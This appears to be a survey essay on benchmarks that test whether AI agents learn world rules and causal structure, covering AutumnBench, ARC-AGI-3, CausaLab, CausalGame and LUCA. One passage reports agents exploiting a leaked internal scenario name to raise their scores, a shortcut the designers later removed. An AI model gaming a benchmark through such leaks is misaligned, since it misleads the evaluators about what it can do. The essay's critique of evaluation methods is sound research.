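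An agent can also undo changes without knowing what those changes did. On a desktop, Ctrl+Z reverses many different edits. In a grid world, an agent could memorise that left undoes right and up undoes down. It could then reverse a long walk through open space by taking the opposite moves in reverse order, so a longer sequence would not reveal the shortcut. An agent can learn a move without learning its reverse, as some of Detkov and Thomson's networks did.

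Sokoban could separate these possibilities, because the opposite move doesn't always undo the agent's last one. If the agent steps left in an empty room, stepping right undoes the move. If a box was in the way, the step left pushes it, and stepping right brings back the agent but not the box. To restore the scene, the agent has to walk around the box, push it from the other side and return to where it started. If the box is now against the left-hand wall, the agent can't get behind it, so the change is permanent.

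An agent that had memorised opposite moves would leave the box where it was. One that understood pushing should walk round the box and push it back, or recognise that it can't undo the move. If an agent failed, the experimenter could ask it to predict the result of each push from the same positions. Correct predictions would suggest that it knew the rule and had trouble planning the return.

An agent could still succeed by using a memorised routine for going around boxes. To check, the experimenter could change the rules so that boxes can be pulled, and tell the agent. Stepping right while pulling the box would then undo the push in one move. An agent that uses the rules to work out how to undo its actions should start pulling at once, while one with a fixed routine would keep walking around the box.

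## AutumnBench: free exploration, then questions about the whole world

An agent trained for reward has little reason to learn anything that doesn't raise its score, such as whether the lamp or the lever opens the corridor's door. Experimenters can avoid this by letting the agent explore without reward, then giving it a task that depends on how the world works.

### Alchemy, a game with new rules every time

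An earlier approach kept the reward but changed the rules so often that an agent could not succeed by memorising them. In *Alchemy* (2021), Wang, King and colleagues built a video game in which the player dips stones in coloured potions and then drops them in a cauldron for points. A potion can change a stone's size, colour or shape, and with it the stone's value, which ranges from −3 to 15 points. The chemistry stays the same for the ten rounds of an episode, and the next episode has a new one, drawn from 167,424 possibilities.

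Some principles never change. For example, potions come in pairs with opposite effects, so a player who has seen what red does also knows what green does. An agent that had learned these principles could work out each new chemistry from a few experiments, and Wang and colleagues wrote a program that does so. These are average scores per episode:

| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| Program that knows the chemistry from the start | 288.5 |
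| Program that infers the chemistry from experiments | 284.4 |
| VMPO, a reinforcement learning agent | 156.2 |
| Program that uses random potions until a stone is worth 15 points | 145.7 |
| IMPALA, another reinforcement learning agent | 140.2 |

A good player who has to discover the chemistry scores only about four points lower than one who already knows it. Yet two strong agents, each trained for more than four million episodes, did only about as well as dipping at random.

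The VMPO agent used as many potions in the last round as in the first, while the inferring program used fewer once it had identified the chemistry. The agent's own dipping revealed enough to work out the chemistry, but the agent didn't use that information. The graphics were not the main problem, since an agent that received a plain list of stones and potions scored 155.4.

When Wang and colleagues gave the agent with the plain list the chemistry as an extra input, its score rose nearly to the inferring program's. Its score improved by a similar amount when they withheld the chemistry but also trained it to count the stones and potions of each kind. The network could therefore learn to use the chemistry, but the reward alone had not led it to do so.

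### Exploring without a reward

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, remove the reward from the learning stage. Their procedure, WorldTest, has four steps:

1. The agent finds out what type of test to expect, but not the particular question.
2. It explores a world for as long as it likes, with no reward. It can reset the world to its starting state at any time.
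3. When the agent chooses to move on, a program turns that world into a test by hiding part of it, changing a rule or setting a target.
4. The agent acts in the resulting world, and its score depends only on what it does there.

By contrast, Alchemy and CausalWorld, a 2021 set of simulated robot tasks for studying causal structure, both reward agents while they learn.

The program in step 3 is a function

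τ(M, ξ) = (M′, R, H)

Here M is the original world, ξ specifies the question, M′ is the altered world, R is the scoring rule and H is the number of steps allowed. The questions are about the whole world, such as whether one state can ever lead to another, so a record of past moves may not contain the answer.

AutumnBench doesn't require the agent to state the rules, unlike benchmarks where it must give a hidden causal graph. People, neural networks and language models can therefore all take the same test, but a correct answer doesn't reveal what the agent believed.

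### One world, three tasks

AutumnBench applies this procedure to 43 grid worlds with three tasks each, or 129 tasks in all. Some of the worlds resemble known games, such as Nim, and others imitate growing plants or sandcastles. Chance affects what happens in 17 of the 43 worlds. At each step, the agent can press an arrow key, click on a cell or do nothing.

In one example world, a grey probe moves around a five-by-five grid with treasures in it, at least one of them hidden. A blue bar shows the squared distance from the probe to the nearest treasure, with an error of at most 1. Clicking on a hidden treasure turns it gold. The three types of task could look like this:

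- *Masked frames.* The agent watches a recording that lists each action. Part of the last picture is covered, and the agent picks the missing part from six options. If the cover hides the probe, an agent that has learned what each key does can work out where the probe is.
- *Change detection.* A rule changes while the agent is playing, and the agent must name the first step that the original rules could not have produced. Suppose the probe is directly beside a visible treasure. The squared distance to the nearest treasure is then at most 1, so the bar can't show more than 2. A reading of 2 may be ordinary error, but a reading of 4 proves that something has changed.
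- *Planning.* The agent must make part of the grid match a target picture, such as one with the hidden treasure in gold, and can no longer reset. It can find the treasure by moving the probe and watching the bar.

Masked frames and planning score 1 or 0. In change detection, the agent gets 1 for naming the right step or the one before, and 0 for anything earlier. If the change came at step t* and the agent names a later step t, its score is

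1.377 / (1 − x·e^(−x)) − 1.178, where x = t / t*

An answer twice as late as it should be earns 0.71, and even an extremely late one earns about 0.20.

### How people and models did

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five models from 2025, and added Claude Opus 4.6 in a 2026 revision. These are the models' average scores, with random play for comparison:

| | Masked frames | Change detection | Planning | Overall |
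|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2% | 19.8% | 55.8% | 39.9% |
| o3 | 27.9% | 22.2% | 32.6% | 27.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2% | 9.5% | 34.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% | 20.3% | 14.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6% | 11.6% | 20.9% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.5% | 7.7% | 20.9% | 15.7% |
| Random play | 16.7% | – | 39.9% | – |

The published human score of 90.2% is based on the 80th percentile of 20 people's scores on each problem, not on a typical person's score. Warrier and colleagues chose that percentile because people recruited online vary in how hard they try. On a task scored right or wrong, it gives full marks if five of the 20 people succeed. Twenty people guessing at random would reach that threshold on about 23% of the masked-frame tasks. Each model had only one attempt at each problem. A fairer comparison would run each model 20 times and take the same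 percentile.

The random player had up to 1,000 moves to reach each planning target, and it did better than all five original models. The models may have given up much sooner, so this doesn't mean that random play is a better strategy. But the random player always reached the target in nine worlds, so a model's success in those worlds is not evidence that it understood anything.

Change detection has a similar weakness. Random play triggered the change 80% of the time on average. Under the scoring formula, an agent that played at random and then named the last step it saw would average at least 16%, beating the scores of three of the six models.

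An agent that knows a world's rules can still score low. Warrier and colleagues tested a program with access to each world's true rules, and it did worse than the human benchmark on all three types of task. For planning, it searched at most ten moves ahead, and for change detection, it made random moves to look for differences.

During exploration, the five original models triggered between 69% and 83% of a world's rules on average, compared with 92.5% for people. As in Alchemy, the agents evidently saw more rules than they managed to use. Exploration still seems to matter, since each model tended to score somewhat higher in worlds where it had triggered more of the rules (correlations of 0.29 to 0.40).

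Claude 4 Sonnet's average on a subset of 24 tasks also varied with the wording of the instructions, from 6% to 26%.

### Resetting as an experiment

Claude 4 Sonnet's notes from one world show how an agent can mistake a coincidence for an effect of its own actions. The model pressed the arrow keys in a grid with a single blue cell and concluded that the left key moved the cell right and the other three moved it left. In the test recording, the cell moved even when nobody pressed a key. The model noticed the contradiction but kept looking for a regular pattern in the movements. The cell had probably been moving on its own, which the model could have discovered by doing nothing for a few steps.

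Doing nothing is a control because it shows what happens without the action. Resets let an agent use this control in longer sequences of actions. Suppose it moves right three times and clicks a button, and a door opens. The door may have opened because of the click, the agent's position, or a hidden timer. To test the click, the agent can reset, move right three times again, and wait instead of clicking. If the door still opens, the click was unnecessary.

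This is the snapshot and branch method, except that the agent does the rewinding. But the agent can't fix the random seed, so when chance affects the outcome, it has to run both versions several times.

People used resets more than the models did. Resets made up about 12.5% of people's actions, and doing nothing made up another 12.5%. For each of the five original models, the two together made up less than 7%, with Claude 4 Sonnet lowest at 2.1%. These are shares of distinct actions, where ten presses of the same arrow key count once, so they don't directly measure frequency. But people reset at least once in every world, while Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds.

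Warrier and colleagues also measured how closely the actions just after each reset matched those just before it. The score is the length of the longest series of actions that appears in the same order in both stretches, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of a stretch. For example, "up, up, left, click" and "up, up, right, click" share three of four actions, for a score of 0.75. People averaged 0.637, and the models ranged from 0.188 for o3 to 0.360 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Although o3 reset in all but three worlds, it seldom repeated its earlier actions afterward.

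Pauses may account for part of the figure for humans. In the interface people used, the world advanced by itself three to eight times a second, and each step without a key press counted as doing nothing. Two stretches with long pauses will therefore match even if the person wasn't deliberately repeating anything. For the models, the world didn't advance by itself. Leaving these steps out of the comparison would show how much they affect the result.

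Warrier and colleagues report an association between resets and performance, and leave a causal test to future work. People and language models differ in many other ways that could explain the gap in scores. A simple test would be to remove the reset button for half of the human participants and check whether their scores fall.

### A rule that changes midway

AutumnBench tells agents when to expect a changed rule. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had no such warning. The test used a simulated *blicket detector*, a device from child psychology that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. The agent puts objects on the detector and takes them off, then has to say which are blickets and whether the detector needs all of them or just one to light up. Agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 got this right every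 time.

In the harder version, the rule changes without notice after the detector has lit up a set number of times. At first the detector might need A and B together, and later C, D and E. Clearing the detector looks like a reset, but it doesn't reset the hidden count, so the agent can't restore the original rule.

The team compared three set-ups. The first was the model alone. The second added a plan: test single objects, then combinations, then weigh the evidence, then verify. The third also had monitors, including one in which another model checks whether a rule that used to work has stopped working, and alerts the agent. Each set-up had 50 runs:

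| Set-up | Answered before the rule changed (all right) | Never lit the detector after the change (all wrong) | Lit it again after the change | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 13 | 7 | 22 of 30 right | 70% |
| With plan | 3 | 14 | 31 of 33 right | 68% |
| With plan and monitors | 4 | 3 | 41 of 43 right | 90% |

The plan had two opposite effects, which left the overall score unchanged. In runs where the agent lit the detector under the new rule, the plan raised accuracy from 73% to 94%. The model alone made eight errors in such runs, and each time it named all five objects, so it had found a combination that worked without finding out which objects mattered. But the plan's systematic testing also triggered the rule change more often, and the agent then often gave the answer that fit the old rule.

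Alderete and colleagues treat the runs in the third column as a trap rather than a failure of reasoning, because the agent answered before it saw any sign of the new rule. That may be true of most of these runs, but the classification is based only on how often the detector lit up. An agent that saw A and B fail and still gave the old answer would be put in the same group.

The gain from 73% to 94% is also less certain than it looks. The team adopted this measure after seeing early results. It compares only the runs in which agents kept going long enough, and those runs may differ between set-ups in other ways.

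The monitors help with changes that their designers foresaw. An alert that the rule seems to have changed gives the agent most of what it needed to work out. The full set-up also had a monitor for cases where the order of placing objects matters, but in those cases the set-up was right in only 30% of runs, compared with 20% for the model alone, and the difference could be due to chance.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the newest models

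The models in these two studies are well behind the best ones now available. More recent scores exist for ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The games come without instructions, so the agent has to discover the rules and the goal. The benchmark also compares how many actions agents and people need, which penalises agents that try everything.

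In spring 2026, the best models could hardly play the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* named one of their common failures "True Local Effect, False World Model", meaning roughly that they knew what a move did but misunderstood the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September a model could solve nearly everything in one of two set-ups. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest results, released on December 4.

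| Date (2026) | Model | Standard set-up | Set-up that keeps earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, while in the other it also keeps its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* had described the same effect in July 2026 for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

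This may matter for AutumnBench too. Its models had access to all their past moves and could keep notes, but they had no access to their reasoning from earlier turns. They might have scored higher with it, though nobody appears to have tested this.

In the set-up that keeps its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed the level. When it could run code, it wrote programs that modelled the rules of a game, and in one game it checked their predictions against what happened. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that also experiments, testing ideas about the rules with short series of actions and keeping a list of the ideas it has ruled out. Running an open model on a single graphics card, this agent scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard in December.

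These results are strong evidence that current models can learn the rules of a small unfamiliar game from few experiments. But ARC-AGI-3 tests them in the same game they have been exploring, where they need only the rules that matter for winning. ARC Prize also notes that its games involve no chance. Running the same models on AutumnBench would show whether they also learn rules they have not yet needed for any goal.

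## CausaLab and CausalGame: good results without the right causal graph

Unlike AutumnBench, several tests from 2026 give agents separate scores for achieving an outcome, such as a correct prediction, and for describing the causes at work. Agents often score higher on the outcome. Part of this gap comes from how the tests score the descriptions, so not all of it is evidence of success without understanding.

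### Simple rules as rivals

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to imitate recordings of an expert in worlds with five variables. The expert first changed variables to see what they affected, then used what it had found to reach a goal. To rule out explanations other than causal knowledge, the team left certain causal links out of the training worlds and included them in the test worlds, so the agent had to discover them by experiment.

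A good score could still have come from a simpler rule, such as acting on whichever variable correlates best with the goal. The team therefore tested simple heuristics in the same worlds. The agent did better than these heuristics, which is evidence that it had learned to experiment and act on the results. But a rule that the team didn't test might have done as well as the agent.

### Predicting a crystal's frequency

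Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausaLab*, ask for the causal model outright. For each episode, a program draws a hidden structural causal model with three to seven variables. They have names such as temperature and conductivity, but the links between them are random, so prior knowledge of physics doesn't help. In most of the worlds, each variable is a base value b plus a weighted sum of its direct causes p:

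X = b + Σ w_p × p

The agent gets records of earlier crystals and can adjust the properties of one experimental crystal a limited number of times. It then has to predict the resonance frequency of a different crystal, whose other properties it can see. At every step, it also records its current hypothesis in a fixed format consisting of the arrows of the causal graph, the equation for the frequency, and the numbers in that equation.

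Unlike do(X = x), the interventions replace only a property's base value and leave the contributions of its causes in place. If an agent sets the temperature to 50, the result is 50 plus whatever the other properties add.

A prediction is right or wrong. For the graph, *precision* is the share of submitted arrows that are real, and *recall* is the share of real arrows that the agent submitted. The F1 score combines them:

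F1 = 2 × correct arrows / (submitted arrows + real arrows)

These are results for worlds with six variables, with GPT-5.2 set to reason at length:

| Evidence available | GPT-5.2, correct predictions | GPT-5.2, graph F1 | GPT-5-mini, correct predictions | GPT-5-mini, graph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 records | 92% | 0.47 | 14% | 0.27 |
| 20 interventions | 82% | 0.31 | 16% | 0.15 |
| 5 records, 20 interventions | 80% | 0.80 | 26% | 0.43 |

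In the condition where GPT-5.2 scored 92% and 0.47, every arrow it submitted was real, and it correctly identified the direct causes of the frequency and their exact weights. It left out the arrows among the other properties, but it could read those properties off the new crystal, so it didn't need to know what produced them. Yang and colleagues treat the two scores as a gap between prediction and understanding, but GPT-5.2 lost points for these omissions, not for wrong arrows.

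Those predictions didn't require much causal reasoning either. In the standard worlds, its causes determine the frequency without noise. With five other properties, the equation for the frequency has six unknown numbers, and 20 records are normally enough to find them by algebra. The fitted equation is also the causal one, because the worlds are designed so that the frequency affects no other property.

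An agent can also find plausible causes but still predict wrongly because it doesn't find the right numbers. When squared terms were added to the equations of four-variable worlds, GPT-5-mini's correct predictions fell from 48% to 24%, while its graph score fell only from 0.79 to 0.74.

Prediction accuracy and graph scores can rank models in opposite orders. In seven-variable worlds, the open-weight model Qwen3.5, when allowed to reason at length, predicted correctly 36% of the time and had a graph score of 0.39, while GPT-5-mini predicted correctly 16% of the time and had a graph score of 0.52. GPT-5.2 led on both measures, with 64% and 0.75.

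### Stopping too early

GPT-5-mini left about half of its interventions unused in the four- and five-variable worlds, in successful and failed runs alike, so unused budget doesn't explain the failures. Failed runs, unlike successful ones, tended to end with the agent submitting a hypothesis that contradicted its own data.

Adding a step that checked the final hypothesis against the data raised correct predictions in four-variable worlds from 48% to 60%. That is only six more correct answers in a set of 50 worlds, which could be chance, but the check takes little extra work.

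Choosing the experiments was also a large part of the difficulty. Given the results of a well-designed series of interventions, GPT-5-mini predicted correctly in 90% of four-variable worlds. Its graph score fell slightly, from 0.79 to 0.73, so the better data helped it fit the frequency but not identify the rest of the structure.

### What a guesser would score

A graph score is hard to interpret without knowing what guessing would achieve. Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, measured this in worlds of four to seven variables. The agents saw some data, made a few interventions and submitted a graph. The last column counts arrows that were missing, superfluous, reversed or left without a direction:

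| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Mistakes per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC, a classical algorithm, plus a simple rule for intervening | 66.9% | 32.8% | 42.7% | 4.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.0% | 29.6% | 31.7% | 7.25 |
| Random graph | 35.0% | 25.0% | 23.6% | 8.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.3% | 19.3% | 22.9% | 9.27 |

PC uses statistical tests to find which variables are directly linked, and the added rule chooses interventions to determine the direction of each link. Sonnet's 31.7% is only eight points better than drawing arrows at random, and GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than random.

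The random score is high because the graphs have so many links. Five variables form ten pairs, and in this benchmark six of the ten have a link. A random arrow joins a linked pair 60% of the time and points the right way in half of those cases, so it is correct 30% of the time. If a guesser submits m arrows, the average score is

F1 = 2 × 0.3m / (m + 6)

The random program picks m anywhere from 0 to 10 and averages 24%. If only three of the ten pairs had a link, it would average 16%. Deb and colleagues measured 16.9% on a sparser set of graphs.

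The formula also rewards guessing more. With m = 10, the score rises to 37.5%. By the same arithmetic, a guesser who drew an arrow between every pair of variables would average about 36% over the whole benchmark, beating Sonnet. Counting mistakes instead rewards guessing less. A blank graph would contain 6.8 mistakes on average, fewer than Sonnet's 7.25. Of the methods in the table, only the classical algorithm beats both strategies, neither of which uses any data.

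Sonnet scored higher, at 36.1%, when it could only observe. It may have used its interventions to revise directions it already had right. This comparison is rough, though, because there were only eight worlds at each of six difficulty levels.

In CausaLab's six-variable worlds, a random guesser of this kind would score about 0.24, far below GPT-5.2's 0.80. GPT-5-mini scored only 0.27 from records alone because it submitted few arrows, but 81% of those arrows were real, compared with about 29% for a guesser. Precision and recall should therefore be reported separately, each with the guesser's result for comparison.

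### The antenna that gives the drone away

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) grades a causal account written in ordinary language. The agent designs a drone by assigning a defence value to each of seven parts, such as the engine, the wings and the antenna. It can send out up to 200 drones in ten batches to see how many survive. It then submits one design, which flies 1,000 missions. In most scenarios, the agent wins if at least 75% of the drones return.

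In the antenna trap, protecting the antenna makes the drone less safe:

1. Storms, which occur on 80% of flights, damage the antenna.
2. An antenna that still works emits signals.
3. The signals help the enemy detect the drone, which leads to combat and often to its loss.

The agent sees damage only on drones that survived. Most of those have broken antennas, and many survived because the antenna broke, but the damage alone makes reinforcing the antenna look like an obvious improvement.

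The simulator calculates the antenna's remaining health as

health = max(0, 50 − damage + min(3.5 × defence, 0.8 × damage))

Suppose a storm does 60 points of damage. With a defence value of 0, the antenna's health drops to 0, so the drone stops transmitting and its chance of detection falls to 30% of the base rate. With a defence value of 20, the antenna keeps 38 points of health, which adds 0.75 × 38/50 = 0.57 to the chance of detection. The best defence value is therefore 0. Even then, only about 82% of drones survive, partly because the antenna keeps transmitting on calm days.

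In one published run, an agent identified the cause correctly. The model, gpt-oss-120b, first assumed that a stronger antenna would help, raised the antenna's defence to 20 and lost four of ten drones. It wrote that this was worse than the earlier flights and that the antenna itself might be attracting the enemy. When it set the defence to 0, 17 of 20 drones survived. The agent concluded that a working antenna emits signals that lead to detection, and submitted the design. In the final test, 82.5% of the drones survived.

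The numbers alone didn't justify the agent's confidence, since a difference between 60% and 85% is not unusual by chance in batches this small. Questioning its first assumption and trying the extreme value helped the agent. In another run, MiMo-V2-Flash saw survival drop to 45% after strengthening the antenna, and responded by strengthening the camera and gun too. Its final design kept the antenna's defence at 10, and 53.2% of the drones survived.

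### High survival without a causal account

Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average survival rate of the 30 models, at 68.0% across 14 scenarios. The best possible designs reach 78% to 85%. But two scenarios in which conditions change before the final test lower the averages a lot, because no model came close to winning either. In the six versions of the antenna trap, Opus averaged 79%, close to the optimum of about 82%.

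An agent could win some scenarios without any causal knowledge. In the other main family of scenarios, hidden electromagnetic interference destroys drones, but low altitude appears to be the cause. A program that set every defence value to 50 won every time in four of the six standard versions, so a win in those versions is not evidence of understanding. Lampinen and colleagues ran the same kind of rival program.

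Language-model judges grade the causal account by comparing it with a statement of the true mechanism. The account is worth up to 11 of the 16 points: five for naming the mechanism, four for pointing out the misleading correlation, and two for a step-by-step explanation with testable predictions. On each of these criteria, 87% to 92% of runs scored zero and only 5% to 7% got full marks.

Chen and colleagues conclude that survival and understanding are largely separate. In the interference scenarios, only two runs reached the top survival tier, and neither earned any causal credit. The antenna scenarios support this less clearly, because the average mark for naming the mechanism, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.05 in the lowest survival tier to 0.42 in the highest. An average of 0.42 means that at most 42% of the top runs received full marks, so many good designs came without a full explanation.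 But agents with better designs were also much more likely to explain them.

The simulator's replies originally included the scenario's internal name, which gave some agents an unintended shortcut. One agent inferred from the words "env_shift" that conditions would change before the final test. In runs where agents repeated the name in their reports, having the name raised survival by an average of 18.5 percentage points. The team removed it before collecting the main results.

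### Does a poor explanation mean poor knowledge?

An agent might know why its design works but fail to write it down. CausalGame's grading makes this quite likely. The judges see the agent's final reflection and a summary of its actions, but not its reasoning along the way, and they must give no credit when the evidence is insufficient. The published instructions ask agents for a high survival rate and don't mention that anyone will grade an explanation, though the request for the reflection may have said more. If the agent in the successful antenna run had only briefly announced its success at the end, its insight about signals could have earned no credit.

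The published examples of grading support this worry. One run got no causal credit after a reflection that the judge called celebratory. Another got none because the judge had not received the true mechanism to compare the account with. The three judges also agreed less on the causal criteria (0.61 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on the others (0.85 to 0.89), though Chen and colleagues attribute this to the large number of zeros.

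CausaLab probably has a similar problem, even though no judge has to interpret its hypotheses. In four-variable worlds, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly every time using just three interventions and no records. Yet its recorded graphs scored 0.32, and its equations about the same. Wrong equations could hardly have produced so many correct predictions. The scores are more likely low because many runs ended without a usable written hypothesis.

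Other evidence suggests that CausalGame's causal marks are meaningful. Among runs whose designs had a survival rate of 75% to 85% during exploration, those with full causal credit did 3.0 points better in the final test than in exploration, while the others did 4.5 points worse. None of the other grades, such as the one for citing data, predicted this change. An agent that has found the mechanism should be less likely to mistake a lucky batch for a good design.

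The designs are also evidence of what an agent understood, and they don't depend on how well it writes. In 9.7% of 504 antenna runs, the agent tried an antenna defence of 5 or less and then submitted a design with 10 or more. Claude Opus 4.5 did this once after seeing 70% survival at 5. An agent that understood the signal would have had little reason to go back to a high defence.

Chen and colleagues also count it as a failure when the agent tried no more than two values for at least one part, which happened in 74.4% of runs. This is weaker evidence, because someone testing the antenna properly would keep the other six parts the same.

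A good causal account is therefore fair evidence that an agent knows the causes, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it doesn't. The theorems on recovering causal models avoid this problem by using only the agent's choices, but they require far more tests. A practical compromise would be to ask the agent to predict the effects of changes it has not tried. For example, testers could ask how many drones would survive with a strong antenna whose transmitter is switched off. An agent that knows about the signal should expect most of them to return, whereas an agent that has learned only that a defence of 0 works would have no reason to expect this.

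### Where the experiments go wrong

Another way to avoid relying on explanations is to examine the experiments that agents run. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this for 13 models, including several recent ones. The agent has to find the direct causes of an outcome among variables with meaningless names. It has a budget for observations and experiments, and experiments use more of it. In an experiment, the agent sets chosen variables to different values in two groups.

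The difficulty is telling direct causes from indirect ones. In the corridor, the timer opens the door only by pulling the lever. If an experimenter changes the timer and lets the lever respond, the door responds too, so the timer looks like a direct cause. If the experimenter holds the lever down and changes only the timer, the door does not respond. An experiment that holds the other variables fixed is a *controlled* experiment.

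Claude Sonnet 4.6 could usually draw the right conclusion from controlled experiments. Given controlled results for every candidate cause, it identified exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 worlds. With uncontrolled results from the same worlds, it did so in nine. But even when the team showed it the causal graph and asked only for the sizes of the effects, it ran no controlled experiments in 15 attempts.

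The team traced each wrong answer in the main set of worlds to the first thing that was missing. Most of these errors came from Sonnet 4.6. The second column gives credit for observations that the agent had bought, if a regression on them would have given the right answer:

| First thing missing | Counting experiments only | Counting observations too |
|---|---|---|
| Any experiment on the variable | 62.3% | 19.2% |
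| Controls | 20.5% | 1.0% |
| Enough samples | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| The right conclusion from sufficient evidence | 2.4% | 65.0% |
| A settled result before answering | 3.6% | 3.6% |

Liu and colleagues conclude from figures like those in the first column that agents fail at designing experiments, not at interpreting them. The second column supports the opposite conclusion, because in most cases the agent already had data that could have settled the question but didn't do the analysis. The agents never ran these regressions, so the team treats the second column as an upper limit on the difference that observations make. Still, a simple program that used only observations found exactly the right causes in 296 of 300 trials, on a fifth of the agents' usual budget. That is possible because these worlds have no hidden variables. With a hidden confounder, the regression could give the wrong answer,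 and the agent would need experiments.

The same rule affects how to interpret some correct answers. In one comparison, the two weakest models settled only 2% and 5% of candidate causes by experiment, yet named exactly the right set of causes in 13% and 33% of runs. They may have guessed well or made good use of observations.

### What repairs them

A budget 125 times larger raised exact answers from 17% to 78%, but only 15% of runs at that budget included a controlled experiment. The agent tested more variables, still mostly without controls. The share of errors caused by never testing a variable fell from 90% to zero, while the share caused by testing without controls rose from 6% to 81%. With four basic statistical tools, the agent did better than this at the smallest budget, because the tools helped it use observations that took up little of the budget.

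Limiting how many samples the agent could buy at once also helped. The number needed in each group to detect an effect of size δ reliably is about

n = 16σ² / δ²

where σ² is the variance of the noise. If σ² is 0.1 and δ is 0.5, for example, about six samples per group are enough. With a limit close to the required number, exact answers rose from 21% to 64%, and the share of runs with a controlled experiment rose from 22% to 73%. Smaller purchases presumably left money for more comparisons. The limit also gave the agent part of the answer, since the designers had worked out the right sample size.

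Three models that had never run controlled experiments ran between 2.7 and 4.5 per episode when given a written five-step procedure. They then found exactly the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of runs, though following instructions doesn't show that a model knows why the controls matter. GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to and was right every time, but two other models that did the same were right in only 60% and 53% of runs. Running controlled experiments is therefore not enough, because an agent also has to test every candidate cause, take enough samples and draw the right conclusion.

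## LUCA: agents that cure a simulated organism without finding the fault

Agents in CausalGame often built drones that survived but didn't explain why the drones survived, though the agents may have known more than they wrote. LUCA, a simulator of invented organisms, largely avoids this problem by requiring the agent to name the faulty part of an organism and say how it has gone wrong. A program marks the answer. The agent then tries to cure the organism, which is scored separately.

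*LUCA* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulator. A companion paper by the same team, *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), investigates why agents that find a cure so often get the diagnosis wrong.

All the numbers are provisional. In November 2026 the team added a note to *LUCA* after an internal review found faults in the simulation code that affect the results. The team said nobody should rely on the results until it has corrected and rerun the experiments. The companion paper reports the same diagnosis and cure scores, so the warning presumably applies to it too.

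### The organism and its fault

Each organism has 20 genes that activate or inhibit one another, three external signals that act on some of the genes, and three visible traits. The names are invented, such as G012 for a gene and "stress-index" for a trait, so an agent can't look up the answer in what it knows of biology. Every gene has an activity between 0 and 1, which the simulator updates until the network settles:

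s_i ← σ(β(Σ_j w_ij s_j + c_i + b_i)) + noise, where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here s_i is the activity of gene i, w_ij is the effect of gene j on gene i (negative for inhibition), c_i is the effect of any active signals, b_i is the gene's own tendency to be active, and β sets how sharply the gene responds. The traits depend on the settled activities, and the agent sees the traits but not the network.

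A hidden fault locks one gene at high or low activity, or leaves one signal permanently on. This pushes at least one trait out of its healthy range. The agent can run up to 31 experiments. Each one can block a gene, raise it to the maximum, partly reduce it, or switch on a signal. That is enough to change each of the 20 genes once, but pushing every gene both up and down would take 40 experiments.

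The agent must submit its diagnosis before it can test a cure, and it can't revise the diagnosis afterwards. Otherwise it could try cures until one worked and then work backwards to a likely fault.

### More cures than diagnoses

These are the average scores on 20 organisms of medium difficulty. A diagnosis earns half a point if it names the right gene or signal but the wrong kind of fault. The cure score is the share of abnormal traits that return to their healthy range.

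| Agent | Diagnosis | Cure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 20% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 10% |
| Program that blocks each gene once | 10% | 70% |
| Random choice | 7.5% | 20% |
| No treatment | – | 15% |

With only 20 organisms, the diagnosis scores are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus runs from about 31% to 79%. Still, the gap between Opus's two scores is far too large to be due to chance.

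Some gap is expected, because diagnosing an organism is harder than curing it. An organism has 43 possible faults (two for each gene and one for each signal), and only one is correct, whereas several treatments may restore the traits. The program that blocks each gene once just adds up the observed effects, and it cured 70% of the organisms. An agent can therefore cure an organism without explaining its fault, but it needs some experiments, because random treatments did hardly better than no treatment.

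The score for no treatment is above zero because in three organisms the abnormal trait was so close to its healthy range that random noise could move it into that range. An earlier version of the scoring program counted every healthy trait, including those that had never been abnormal, so doing nothing could earn two thirds of the marks. A reviewer noticed this, and the table uses the corrected scores.

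### Why treating the wrong gene works

A network of two genes is enough to show how a cure can leave the fault in place. Suppose gene A inhibits gene B, and B produces a trait:

- B = 1 − A
- Trait = B

In a healthy organism, A is 0.5, so B and the trait are 0.5 too. When a fault locks A at 0, B and the trait rise to 1. Halving B's activity brings the trait back to 0.5, but A is still stuck at 0.

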